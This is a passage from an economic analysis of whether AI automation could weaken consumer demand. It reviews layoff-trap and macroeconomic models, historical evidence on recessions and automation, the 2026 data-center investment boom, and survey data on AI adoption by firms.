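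Benzell's mechanism is unlikely to hold back AI soon. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so the boom alone could last longer than the period most forecasts of AI's effects cover. Pension funds and governments would also have time to notice that savings were falling. The model assumes that how much young people save depends on their wages, not on the return they could earn. If people instead saved more when capital became scarce and returns rose, the shortage would at least partly correct itself.

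### Whether workers are already losing income

All of these mechanisms require AI to reduce workers' income. The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for such effects in American employment. Imas told Patel that in its latest report "you really have to squint to see anything happening", even in software engineering, the occupation most exposed to AI. The one faint signal was that jobs for junior programmers were growing slightly more slowly than before. Imas also warned that some firms may attribute layoffs to AI mainly to avoid looking behind the times, so announcements of AI layoffs are poor evidence of AI's effect on employment.

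A November 2026 report by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US gives more cause for concern. It estimated that the United States had 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to less hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

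The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the start of the job losses to late 2022, when firms had barely begun to use generative AI. It also notes that the same industries kept expanding their output, which would be expected both from automation and from firms cutting staff after hiring too many people. The difference in beginners' postings is better evidence of an effect from AI, because higher interest rates should reduce hiring in other industries as well, but that effect is much smaller than the headline number suggests.

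Even the whole gap would reduce spending only slightly. If each missing job paid $100,000 a year, the lost wages would total $150 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. The actual loss must be smaller, since many of the people affected have found other work. In Imas's static model, where savings vanish, a fall of half a percentage point in the labor share lowers output by about 0.9%.

AI may also be reducing pay without reducing the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations in which people use AI most, then compared these with other occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the high-use occupations and found no detectable effect on employment. By what they call a conservative estimate,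 the loss is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

The largest declines were among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners showed no significant effect. This pattern would hurt demand most, because poorer households spend more of each dollar. It is also a reason to doubt that AI was the cause, since employers short of staff after the pandemic raised low pay unusually fast, and the later slowdown could look like an effect of AI in a comparison that starts in 2023. If the whole $28 billion moved from workers to owners, consumption would fall by about $20 billion at Imas's propensities to consume, which is less than a tenth of a percent of GDP. The ten-point fall in the labor share in the Citrini memo would reduce labor income by about $3 trillion a year, more than a hundred times the $28 billion.

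## Whether weak sales would make firms automate less

If automation cuts wages and people buy less, firms might respond by automating less. Falling demand would then slow automation more as AI spread. The Citrini memo instead assumes that struggling firms buy more AI, while Imas's model takes the amount of automation as given. A firm's response would depend partly on how much of the lost spending would have gone to that firm.

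### Firms that can see the damage coming

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that know exactly how their layoffs reduce spending, to see whether this makes them automate less. A sector has N identical firms. Each starts with the same number of tasks, all done by people, and chooses the share a to automate. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and connecting AI to each further task costs more. Connecting it to the last task costs k × a, where k measures how hard it is for the firm to reorganize.

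Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of the lost pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

The firms share the sector's sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task loses only ℓ / N itself, and its rivals lose the rest. Economists call this a demand externality, a loss of sales that one firm's layoffs cause to other firms and that the firm ignores. Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per task changes by

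s × a − k × a² / 2 − ℓ × (average a across all firms)

When one firm raises a slightly, it gains s, pays k × a and loses ℓ / N, because it makes up only one Nth of the average. Its profit is highest where these balance, which gives

chosen rate = (s − ℓ / N) / k

If all the firms moved together, the average would rise as fast as a, and the rate that maximizes their combined profit would be

jointly best rate = (s − ℓ) / k

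Neither rate can go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of lost pay, so ℓ is 0.35. If k is 1, firms that ignored demand altogether would automate 70% of tasks.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated (%) | Profit gained per task (% of the wage) | Workers' income (100 = before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 6.1 | 76 |
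| 2 | 53 | 4.6 | 63 |
| 5 | 63 | 2.2 | 56 |
| 20 | 68 | 0.6 | 52 |
| Very many | 70 | 0 | 51 |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales caused by its automation, so it automates half as much as it would if it ignored demand. With five competing firms, the prospect of lost sales lowers the automation rate by only seven percentage points, to 63%, and with very many firms it has no effect. In that last case, lost sales cancel the entire saving from automation, leaving owners no better off than before AI, while workers lose half their income. The cost of reorganizing, set by k, still limits automation however many firms there are. Doubling k would cut the five firms' rate to 32%, while reducing it to 0.63 would lead them to automate everything.

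The rate of automation each firm chooses doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so no firm can gain by waiting. The conflict is clearest when reorganizing costs nothing. If s is 0.3 and ℓ is 0.35, each of five firms gains 0.23 per task by automating, whatever the others do, but each loses 0.05 per task when all of them automate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the five firms wouldn't escape it through foresight or informal discussion.

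Concern about lost sales matters more when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs 90% as much as human labor, five firms automate 3% of tasks instead of the 10% they would automate if they ignored lost sales, and three firms automate none. As AI gets cheaper, the same loss of sales affects the decision less.

The example probably still overstates how much weak sales would discourage automation. Few people spend half their pay on the products of the industry that employs them. The figure is reasonable only if the "sector" is all the ordinary goods and services that households buy, and then N is very large. Even Walmart, the largest American retailer, receives two or three cents of each dollar that American consumers spend. In the model, a firm with a fortieth of sales would automate 69% of tasks, one percentage point less than if it ignored demand.

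### When sales fall for other reasons

The formula for the automation rate that firms choose does not include the level of sales, so firms in the basic model automate just as much if a stock market crash leads customers to spend less. Each firm keeps producing the same quantity and sells it for whatever it can get, so AI saves the same amount on each task when the price falls.

Sales do matter in an extension of the model in which AI produces more per task than a person. A firm that automates more than its rivals then gains market share, which is worth less when the market is smaller. If AI produces 25% more than a person and customers spend 1.6 times the wage on each task's output before automation, five firms automate about 85% of tasks. If that spending is a quarter lower, they automate about 78%, so weak sales slow deployment only slightly here.

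More productive AI widens the gap between the automation rate firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly. All five firms try to take customers from one another and none succeeds, so their combined profit is still highest at a rate of 35%. A lower price of AI raises both rates by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. The gap eventually closes if AI becomes so cheap and easy to use that the firms would automate everything even if they acted together, which in the example requires k to fall to 0.35.

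### Policies that change the firms' choice

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies. Applied to the five firms in the example, their formulas give these rates:

| Policy | Tasks automated (%) | Jointly best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 35 |
| Unconditional basic income | 63 | 35 |
| Tax on profits | 63 | 35 |
| Firms give workers all their profits | 58 | 35 |
| Three of the five firms coordinate | 49 (the other two: 63) | 35 |
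| Workers recover 60% of lost pay, not 30% | 66 | 50 |
| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35 | 35 |

A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates, and a profit tax takes the same fraction of its profit, so neither changes how much it automates. But a basic income could increase automation if higher profits attracted new firms, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost demand. Giving workers a share of profits would return some of the lost spending to the sector, but no firm would do this voluntarily, because its rivals would receive most of the extra sales. If some firms agreed to automate less, the others would benefit from their restraint, and each firm in the agreement would gain by secretly breaking it.

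Retraining and benefits narrow the gap from 28 points to 16, mainly by making more automation worthwhile. The five firms automate slightly more than before. If retraining led displaced workers to better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, automation would add to demand and firms would automate too little.

Only the tax on automated tasks closes the gap completely. Its rate is ℓ × (1 − 1 / N), the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. In the example, the tax is 28% of the wage and nearly halves deployment, slowing it far more than the firms' own concern for demand does. A government could use the revenue to retrain workers, which would reduce the tax needed later. But the government would have to find out how much each firm had automated, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records, and firms might move the work abroad. Once automating everything is best even for the firms as a group,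 the tax has no purpose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then recommend a basic income paid for by taxing profits.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The basic model keeps wages fixed, but layoffs would probably lower them. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, AI would save 0.5 per task instead of 0.7, and the five firms would automate 44% of tasks instead of 63%. At a wage of 0.5 they would automate about 17%. Lower wages therefore slow automation much more than fear of losing customers does. They also make workers poorer, and minimum wages limit how far wages can fall.

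Owners in the basic model spend nothing in the sector. If they spent 20% of their profits there, the automation rate firms choose would fall only from 63% to 62%, because a firm's rivals would still receive most of that spending. The model also leaves out what AI suppliers do with the money they receive, and whether anyone invests the owners' savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that an automation tax would be unjustified if falling interest rates brought those savings back into use. They argue that demand is lost if rates are already near zero or if displaced workers cannot borrow against future pay. They do not derive this from their model, which has only one period and no interest rate.

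Because the game is played once, firms also cannot punish a rival that automates too much. In a repeated game, a few large competitors might restrain one another, as they sometimes do on price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rivals cannot easily observe how much a firm has automated, that automation is hard to undo, and that cheating is harder to detect when there are many firms. Their reply is convincing for call centers, of which there are thousands, but less so for an industry with three firms.

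A more serious problem is that the model measures losses in money. In the model, every firm sells all it can make, so automation lowers prices and leaves output unchanged. Customers whose income comes from elsewhere get the same goods for less, but the total loss does not count their gain. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to Citrini, similarly argues that if the software company ServiceNow's revenue falls, its customers' costs fall too. Workers in the example would still be worse off, but counting customers' gains weakens the claim that automation destroys value rather than just moving it.

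The model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, which includes saving, capital and owners' income, gives a less definite result. Based on American data on AI adoption, investment, share ownership and household spending, it places the current economy near the boundary between automation lowering total consumption and raising it. The data are rough proxies, so a small error in any of them could change the answer.

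The theory of the layoff trap would gain support if profits fell in industries with many competitors as they replaced staff. Under ordinary theories of competition, a technology that cuts costs should not reduce firms' profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. They acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to test the prediction.

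### Falling margins as a reason to automate faster

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds a reaction that the layoff trap lacks. Firms whose sales disappoint them automate faster to protect their profits, as in the Citrini scenario. In Chen's model the labor share changes over time according to

change in labor share = −d × f − β × π + ρ

The fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated is d, and f is the direct replacement of workers, which depends on wages, the cost of AI and how fast AI improves. The gap between expected and actual demand, as a fraction of expected demand, is π, and β is how strongly firms react to it. New tasks for people appear at the rate ρ. Chen derives three possible outcomes. New tasks may keep up with replacement, the labor share may settle at a lower level, or the spiral may continue unchecked and drive the labor share to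 zero.

The proof in the main text contradicts this description. Chen takes a small deviation x of the labor share from its settled level and finds that

rate of change of x = −(d × f′ − ρ′ + β × c) × x

where c is the fraction of wages that workers spend, and f′ and ρ′ are the responses of replacement and new tasks to better AI. A deviation dies out if the bracket is positive. A larger d × f′ should therefore make the economy more stable, yet Chen writes that stability requires d × f′ not to be too large. The firms' reaction to weak sales, β × c, also comes out as stabilizing, although it is what drives the spiral. Setting the bracket to zero doesn't produce the threshold that Chen states, either.

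The mechanism can still make sense. Whether the labor share is stable depends on how each term responds to the labor share, not to better AI. In Chen's model, workers spend a fraction c of their income and owners spend 1 − c, so when the labor share falls by one point, consumption falls by 2c − 1 points of GDP. If c is 0.8, that is 0.6 points. If β is 0.5 a year, firms' reaction then lowers the labor share by about another 0.3 points a year. Lower wages have the opposite effect because they make workers cheaper to keep. If they slow replacement by 0.4 points a year, the decline dies out, but if they slow it by only 0.1, the decline accelerates. There is no good estimate of either effect for AI, so the model cannot predict which would be larger.

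A runaway spiral is less likely than the theorem suggests for two other reasons. Because π measures how far sales fall short of expectations, the reaction stops once firms expect lower sales, so the spiral continues only if firms are repeatedly surprised. Chen's figures also imply that AI will eventually do only about 48% of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a labor share of zero.

Chen calls the paper a stress test, not a forecast, and its evidence on wages is weak. Across 22 occupational groups, pay grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But pay in those groups had also grown more slowly from 2015 to 2019, and the difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance.

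### What a recession does to automation

A firm with fewer orders has less work to automate. This is the most ordinary reason for weak sales to slow deployment, and neither model includes it. Suppose setting up AI to answer calls costs $2 million and saves $4 a call. A company with a million calls a year recovers the cost in six months, or in a year if calls halve, and would probably go ahead either way. A company with 100,000 calls a year needs five years, or ten if calls halve, and may well decide against it. Weak sales should therefore delay smaller projects the most.

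Recessions also leave firms with less cash, lenders more cautious, and managers unsure whether customers will return. American business investment fell by about 15% in 2009. Some firms keep skilled staff through a slump because replacing them later would be expensive, and they save little by automating work that those staff already have time to do.

Other effects of a recession speed up automation. Reorganizing takes people away from production, which matters less when sales are low. A firm whose sales have fallen by 10% can put a tenth of its staff on a redesign and lose almost no output. Managers who would not dismiss staff in a good year may do so in a bad one, then find they can manage without rehiring. If many firms cut back on AI at once, the price of computing may fall. Weak firms also close, and their old methods go with them. During the Great Depression, many of the car plants that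 closed were small and used older craft methods, while the survivors were more often mass producers.

The best-known evidence that recessions speed up automation comes from routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical work and operating machines. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that about nine tenths of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s happened within about a year of a recession. Before the mid-1980s, routine jobs came back when the economy recovered. They did not come back in the recoveries after 1991, 2001 and 2009, which explains most of the slow recovery in total employment.

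This evidence shows when jobs disappeared, not when firms installed machines. A firm may buy software for years but keep its clerks until sales fall. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out in 2015 that many routine workers are in construction and manufacturing, which lose jobs in every recession. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) looked at 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots. If automation by itself had caused the slow American recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too.

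In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used job advertisements to compare American metropolitan areas that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with areas it hit lightly. Employers in the hard-hit areas became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education or experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer or analytical skills. Employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work, but the higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, by which time unemployment had largely recovered. The employers that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment. This is the strongest evidence that a recession changes how firms produce, but because it compares areas with each other, it cannot show whether the country as a whole automated more than it would have without a recession.

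Demand returned after all of these recessions, and firms that had cut staff met it with fewer people and more equipment. If automation itself kept wages down, demand might not recover, and firms would have less reason to invest. The evidence therefore applies best to a recession that arrives while AI is spreading, whatever its cause. Established firms would probably then pause spending at first but still adopt AI somewhat sooner than without the recession. The pause should be shorter than in earlier recessions, because firms can rent AI models instead of buying equipment.

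## Interest rates, public spending and the AI investment boom

A central bank can offset spending lost to lower wages by cutting interest rates, and a government can do it by redistributing income to people who will spend it. Neither has yet had to do so because of AI. Technology companies are spending heavily on data centers, and rising share prices have made many households richer. Offsetting the lost spending would be harder if data center investment fell after automation had already reduced labor's share of income.

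### A slump or a boom from the same technology

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which machines can do a share J of all tasks. Firms automate every task they can, because machines are cheaper. If K is the stock of machines and L is employment, then

output = (a × K / J)^J × (b × L / (1 − J))^(1 − J)

Here a and b are the productivity of machines and of workers. Owners of capital receive a share J of income and workers receive the rest, 1 − J. Better AI raises J. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners, whom Fornaro and Wolf take to be the richest tenth of households, value wealth for its own sake and save a larger part of their income as they grow richer. Pay in dollars adjusts slowly, so employment can stay too low for years.

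Output equals workers' spending, which is (1 − J) × output, plus owners' consumption and investment. Subtracting workers' spending from both sides gives

J × output = owners' consumption + investment

If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) fixed, both terms on the right depend only on capital income, which is the term on the left. Only one level of capital income balances the equation, so it cannot change when J rises. In Fornaro and Wolf's example J goes from 0.40 to 0.43, and output must fall to 0.40 / 0.43, or 93% of its old level. With their parameters, the equations give these long-run results:

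| | Before AI | Interest rate held fixed | Full employment | Rate stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 | 102 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 36 | 33 |
| Real interest rate on bonds (%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |

When the interest rate stays fixed, workers bear the entire loss. Employment falls by 13%, though those who keep their jobs earn slightly more per hour. Investment stays flat because weak sales cancel the incentive to buy machines.

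If the central bank instead cuts rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. At first, investment rises and workers' consumption drops, because workers lose part of their income before firms have built the machines that raise output. Workers end up with about 5% more than they started with. Fornaro and Wolf assumed the size of the boom, choosing parameters that make output rise by 10%, which is between the lowest and highest published estimates of AI's effect.

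The model assumes that firms always automate as much as they can, so it can't show whether weak demand discourages automation. It does show that firms own about a fifth fewer machines in the slump than at full employment, although machines do the same share of tasks.

### Inflation early, low interest rates later

Keeping everyone employed at first requires lower real pay, because machines have taken over some tasks and firms want fewer workers at the current wage. If the whole rise in J came at once, before firms had built any new machines, real pay would have to fall by about 4%. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so the fall has to come from higher prices. If the central bank did not allow the extra inflation, there would be unemployment for a while. Later, as machines accumulate and productivity rises, inflation falls slightly below target.

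Kevin Warsh, then a prospective chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that AI would lower inflation by raising productivity. In the model, prices fall if the productivity gain is large, but rise if AI displaces many workers for a small gain.

The interest rate becomes a problem in later years. The natural rate rises while firms are building machines and falls once they have enough, because workers have a smaller share of income to spend. In the example, it ends at about −0.4%. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the central bank cannot push the real rate below zero, so the real rate stays 0.4 points above the natural rate. As a result, output ends only 2% above its old level instead of 10%.

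This assumption makes the zero lower bound seem more dangerous than it probably is. The bound applies to the interest rate before adjusting for inflation, so if people expect 2% inflation, a central bank can lower the real rate to −2%, which is low enough for the example. With a ten-point fall in the labor share, as in the Citrini scenario, the natural rate would be about −1.9%, just above that limit. The starting point of 0.5% is also low. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 2.7% in May 2026, although a long-term yield is only a rough guide to the rate a central bank sets. Automation would have to lower the labor share a great deal, or coincide with another reason for low rates, before the zero lower bound kept central banks from cutting rates far enough.

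### Subsidies, transfers and public ownership

Fornaro and Wolf favor an employment subsidy, which pays firms part of their wage bill and which the government finances by taxing owners. A cut in payroll taxes works the same way. If the subsidy covers a fraction s of wages, workers' income as a share of output becomes

(1 − J) / (1 − s)

In the example, a 5% wage subsidy is needed to bring labor's share of income back from 57% to 60%, at a cost of 3% of GDP. The subsidy raises spending, because workers spend what they receive, and lowers prices by reducing firms' costs. It therefore addresses both the early inflation and the later weak demand.

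In a slump, the subsidy raises investment by giving firms more customers. At full employment, the extra spending by workers forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. A subsidy large enough to make people cheaper than machines would slow deployment directly, as a tax on automated tasks would.

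Their paper does not compare subsidies with cash transfers, but its logic implies that a dollar taken from owners and given to workers adds about as much to spending either way. A transfer would not lower firms' costs, so it would not help with inflation. But it reaches people without jobs and still works if little paid work remains. In Imas's example, where the labor share falls to 5% and workers need about 57% of national income, a wage subsidy would have to cover 91% of all pay.

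Transfers are also easier to aim at people who will spend them quickly. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, recommends larger unemployment benefits, food aid and child tax credits in a downturn. The institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* argues that checks for everyone cost a lot relative to the spending they produce. It also warns that recent cuts to food aid and Medicaid have weakened the programs that expand automatically in a recession.

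The public investment fund that Imas proposes would affect demand much as a transfer does if it paid the money out, but it would take far longer to set up. To replace the 3% of GDP in the example, a fund that paid out 4% of its assets a year would need assets worth 75% of GDP. That is about $24 trillion, more than half of the roughly $40 trillion in shares that American households own. A fund could therefore protect incomes over decades but could not end a sudden slump.

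How governments raise the money matters as much as how they pay it out. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares income taxes that fund a basic income, wealth taxes, and state ownership of shares. In its model, governments stay solvent if they tax enough, whoever owns the capital, but a universal income funded from too small a tax base leads to ever-growing debt. A country in the model that buys its AI from abroad also pays foreign suppliers license fees worth about an eighth of its output. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or AI tokens largely miss these fees, and only a levy on the AI supplier's local revenue or on the cross-border payment reaches them. The model assumes that the economy always produces all it can, so the results show how governments could raise the money but not whether spending it would end a slump.

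### What earlier improvements in technology did

Better technology has reduced employment and investment before, at least briefly. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, studied 29 American industries from 1949 to 1996. Total factor productivity is a poor measure of technology from year to year because it also rises when firms work their staff and machines harder. That extra effort is hard to observe but tends to move with hours per worker, so they used hours per worker to correct for it. They also adjusted for industries in which larger output lowers unit costs. The table adds up their yearly estimates of what followed a 1% improvement in technology.

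| Change from before the improvement (%) | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Hours worked | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Employment | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Business investment | −1.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Housing and durable goods | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Basu and colleagues think slow price changes are the most likely reason. If a firm can make the same goods with fewer people but has not yet lowered its prices, it sells no more than before, so it needs fewer workers and machines. Once prices fall, sales and hiring recover. In a study of Italian firms by Domenico Marchetti and Francesco Nucci, only the firms that rarely changed their prices cut hours, which supports this explanation.

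Central banks could prevent the dip by cutting interest rates promptly, but they learn about better technology late. The Federal Reserve's rate fell by about a percentage point in the year of the improvement, yet prices still ended up about 1% lower, a sign that the Fed had done too little. The fall in hours was about half as large after 1979 as before, which might reflect better policy or just chance. Business investment fell more after 1979 than before.

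Economists dispute whether technology improvements reduce hours worked in the short run. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson found that the improvements raised hours immediately when they used the level of hours worked per person instead of its growth. Basu and colleagues reply that methods with quite different assumptions mostly show a fall in hours.

If the estimates hold for AI, the delay to deployment would be short. If AI raised technology by an extra 1% every year and the responses simply added up, hours worked would be about 0.6% lower for two years and back above their old level by the fourth year. Business investment would recover by the third year.

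This evidence is reassuring about prices that adjust slowly but less so about falling wages. Most of the improvements in the sample did not move income from workers to owners, the shift that makes the slump permanent in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Prices also fell after the historical improvements but rise at first in the model, so early price data could help show which kind of technology AI is. Falling prices alongside fast productivity growth would point to the historical pattern, while rising prices with weak hiring would point to displacement, unless energy costs or tariffs explained the price increases.

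### The investment boom of 2026

So far business investment has boomed, because technology companies are building ahead of the productivity gains they expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings. It rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts from last spring put it at $755 billion for 2026. The forecast equals 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. The comparison is loose, because the companies report worldwide spending that also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

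The effect on American growth is smaller than these sums suggest. In the third quarter of 2026, by the first official estimate, the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, business investment at 12.7% and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But many of the chips and servers came from abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, shows that after the November revision AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal, so they roughly cancelled out in the growth figures.

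Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, gives the revised US growth rate for the third quarter as 4.3% and reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off it. This does not mean that the equipment reduced growth. GDP subtracts imports only because it has already counted them as investment or consumption, so a server bought from abroad leaves GDP unchanged. The quarter was also unusual because companies hurried to import equipment before a tariff took effect on December 4.

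The boom can also displace other spending. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to data centers squeezing out home building. High mortgage rates are an obvious alternative explanation. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate, which suggests that lost wages have not caused a shortfall in demand so far.

Share prices have supported some of that consumption. EPI uses the standard estimate that households spend about two cents more for each extra dollar of stock market wealth. If share prices fell by a quarter, households would lose about $10 trillion and spend about $200 billion less, or 0.65% of GDP. *Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good for U.S. Growth?* (Patterson and Thakker, 2025) uses estimates of roughly three to five cents over one to two years, which imply that the same fall would reduce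 spending by 0.9 to 1.6% of GDP.

### The profits that the spending presupposes

Wachter and Wachter work backward from the investment to the gain in productivity that would justify it. They treat the $155 billion of 2022 as the normal rate of replacement. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned capital worth $620 billion. In their model the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity in the AI sector. If productivity is multiplied by m, the companies expand their capital to m times its old value and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Over 2024 to 2027 they therefore invest

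620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75 × m)

Actual and projected investment over those years totals $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure, $1,090 billion, themselves because no company has published a full forecast. Stopping the calculation at the end of 2026 lowers m to about 2.

If productivity were 2.7 times as high, the AI sector's yearly output would rise from about $870 billion to $2.3 trillion, and GDP would rise by about 5%. Customers still spend far less than that on AI. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, estimated that spending on generative AI outside China was $110 billion in the year to June 2026, and $175 billion a year at June's rate. Spending would have to double every year for about three years to match the extra $1.5 trillion of output. Azhar's estimate excludes gains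 that companies make without selling AI, such as better-targeted advertising, but includes AI laboratories' own payments for computing, which investors partly fund.

The calculation shows what the companies must believe if they are investing sensibly, but not whether they are right. They may be too optimistic, or each may be investing as if it will win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter tested the second possibility by treating each company as the only survivor. The required multiple still ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so rivalry alone does not explain the spending.

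Investment would probably fall sharply even if the companies were right about the productivity gain from AI. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, that gain arrives but no further one follows, and yearly investment settles at $441 billion, about 60% below the estimate for 2027, because the companies have finished building. Only another gain of the same size would keep spending near its 2027 level, at about $1.2 trillion a year. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of at least one such gain by 2030 at 75%, but they chose the odds to represent maximum uncertainty.

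### If the building stops

If the five companies halved their $755 billion budget, and half of the cut fell on imports or sites abroad, spending on American output would drop by about $190 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. If share prices also fell by a quarter, the combined loss would be between 1.2 and 2.2% of GDP, enough to bring growth close to zero and possibly cause a recession.

A bust in AI investment would look different from a demand shortfall caused by automation. Investment and share prices would fall first, profits would shrink, and construction workers and equipment makers would lose income. Productivity need not rise, and the labor share might even go up. In an automation slump, productivity and the profit share would be high while consumer sales were weak. American data do not fit this pattern yet. According to EPI, the profit share of nonfinancial companies fell by about two percentage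 points between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

Interest rate cuts and temporary public spending suit an investment bust, because demand recovers once other industries take up the idle workers. A demand shortfall caused by automation lasts as long as the labor share stays low, so it needs lasting subsidies or transfers. EPI expects little financial contagion from a bust because companies had paid for most of the building from their profits, much as the late 1990s boom was funded by selling shares, unlike the housing boom. That judgment rests on data to the end of 2025, and investment has roughly doubled since. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match.

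A bust would spread existing AI faster but delay better AI. The chips already in data centers would keep running, and owners short of customers would rent them out cheaply, so firms could use current models for more tasks. This benefit would fade quickly. If a quarter of the remaining equipment were lost each year, only about a third would be left after four years, whereas American railroads kept most of their track for decades after their building boom. Buildings and power connections would last longer. AI laboratories that depend on investors would train fewer new models, which would delay the use of AI for tasks slightly beyond today's systems.

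In an automation slump, AI suppliers would stay profitable and computing would stay in demand, but the suppliers' customers would sell less and have less reason to add capacity. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms would then automate the same share of tasks with fewer machines.

An investment bust and weak consumer spending could also arrive together. In that model, the investment needed for automation holds up demand at first, hiding the weakness of workers' spending until the investment ends. A government that mistook the result for an ordinary investment bust would cut interest rates and withdraw its support after a year or two. Consumption would then not recover, and firms that had postponed their AI projects until customers returned would keep waiting.

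## How fast AI is spreading and what forecasters conclude

By the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of American firms used AI and about two fifths of American workers used it for their jobs, but workers used it in only about a twentieth of all working hours. A forecaster can make AI look widespread or marginal by choosing which of these figures to use.

### Firms, workers and hours

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and has asked them about AI since September 2023. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% then to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). When the bureau began asking about use in any business function in November 2025, the share jumped to about 18%, although firms' actual use had changed little. On the new question, the share of all firms rose from 17.3% in early November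 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's data. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees used AI in October, compared with 40.7% of firms with 250 or more, up from about 30% in February.

This survey is easy to misread. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the survey's data in which large firms seemed to be giving up on AI, because the share using it had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. That share has risen strongly since. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so later answers may not be comparable with earlier ones.

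AI use has risen similarly in other rich countries. Across OECD member countries, 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). In 2025, 52% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used it. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that use among firms with ten or more employees rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. A separate British government survey found that AI use doubled from 16% to 32% in a single year (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*).

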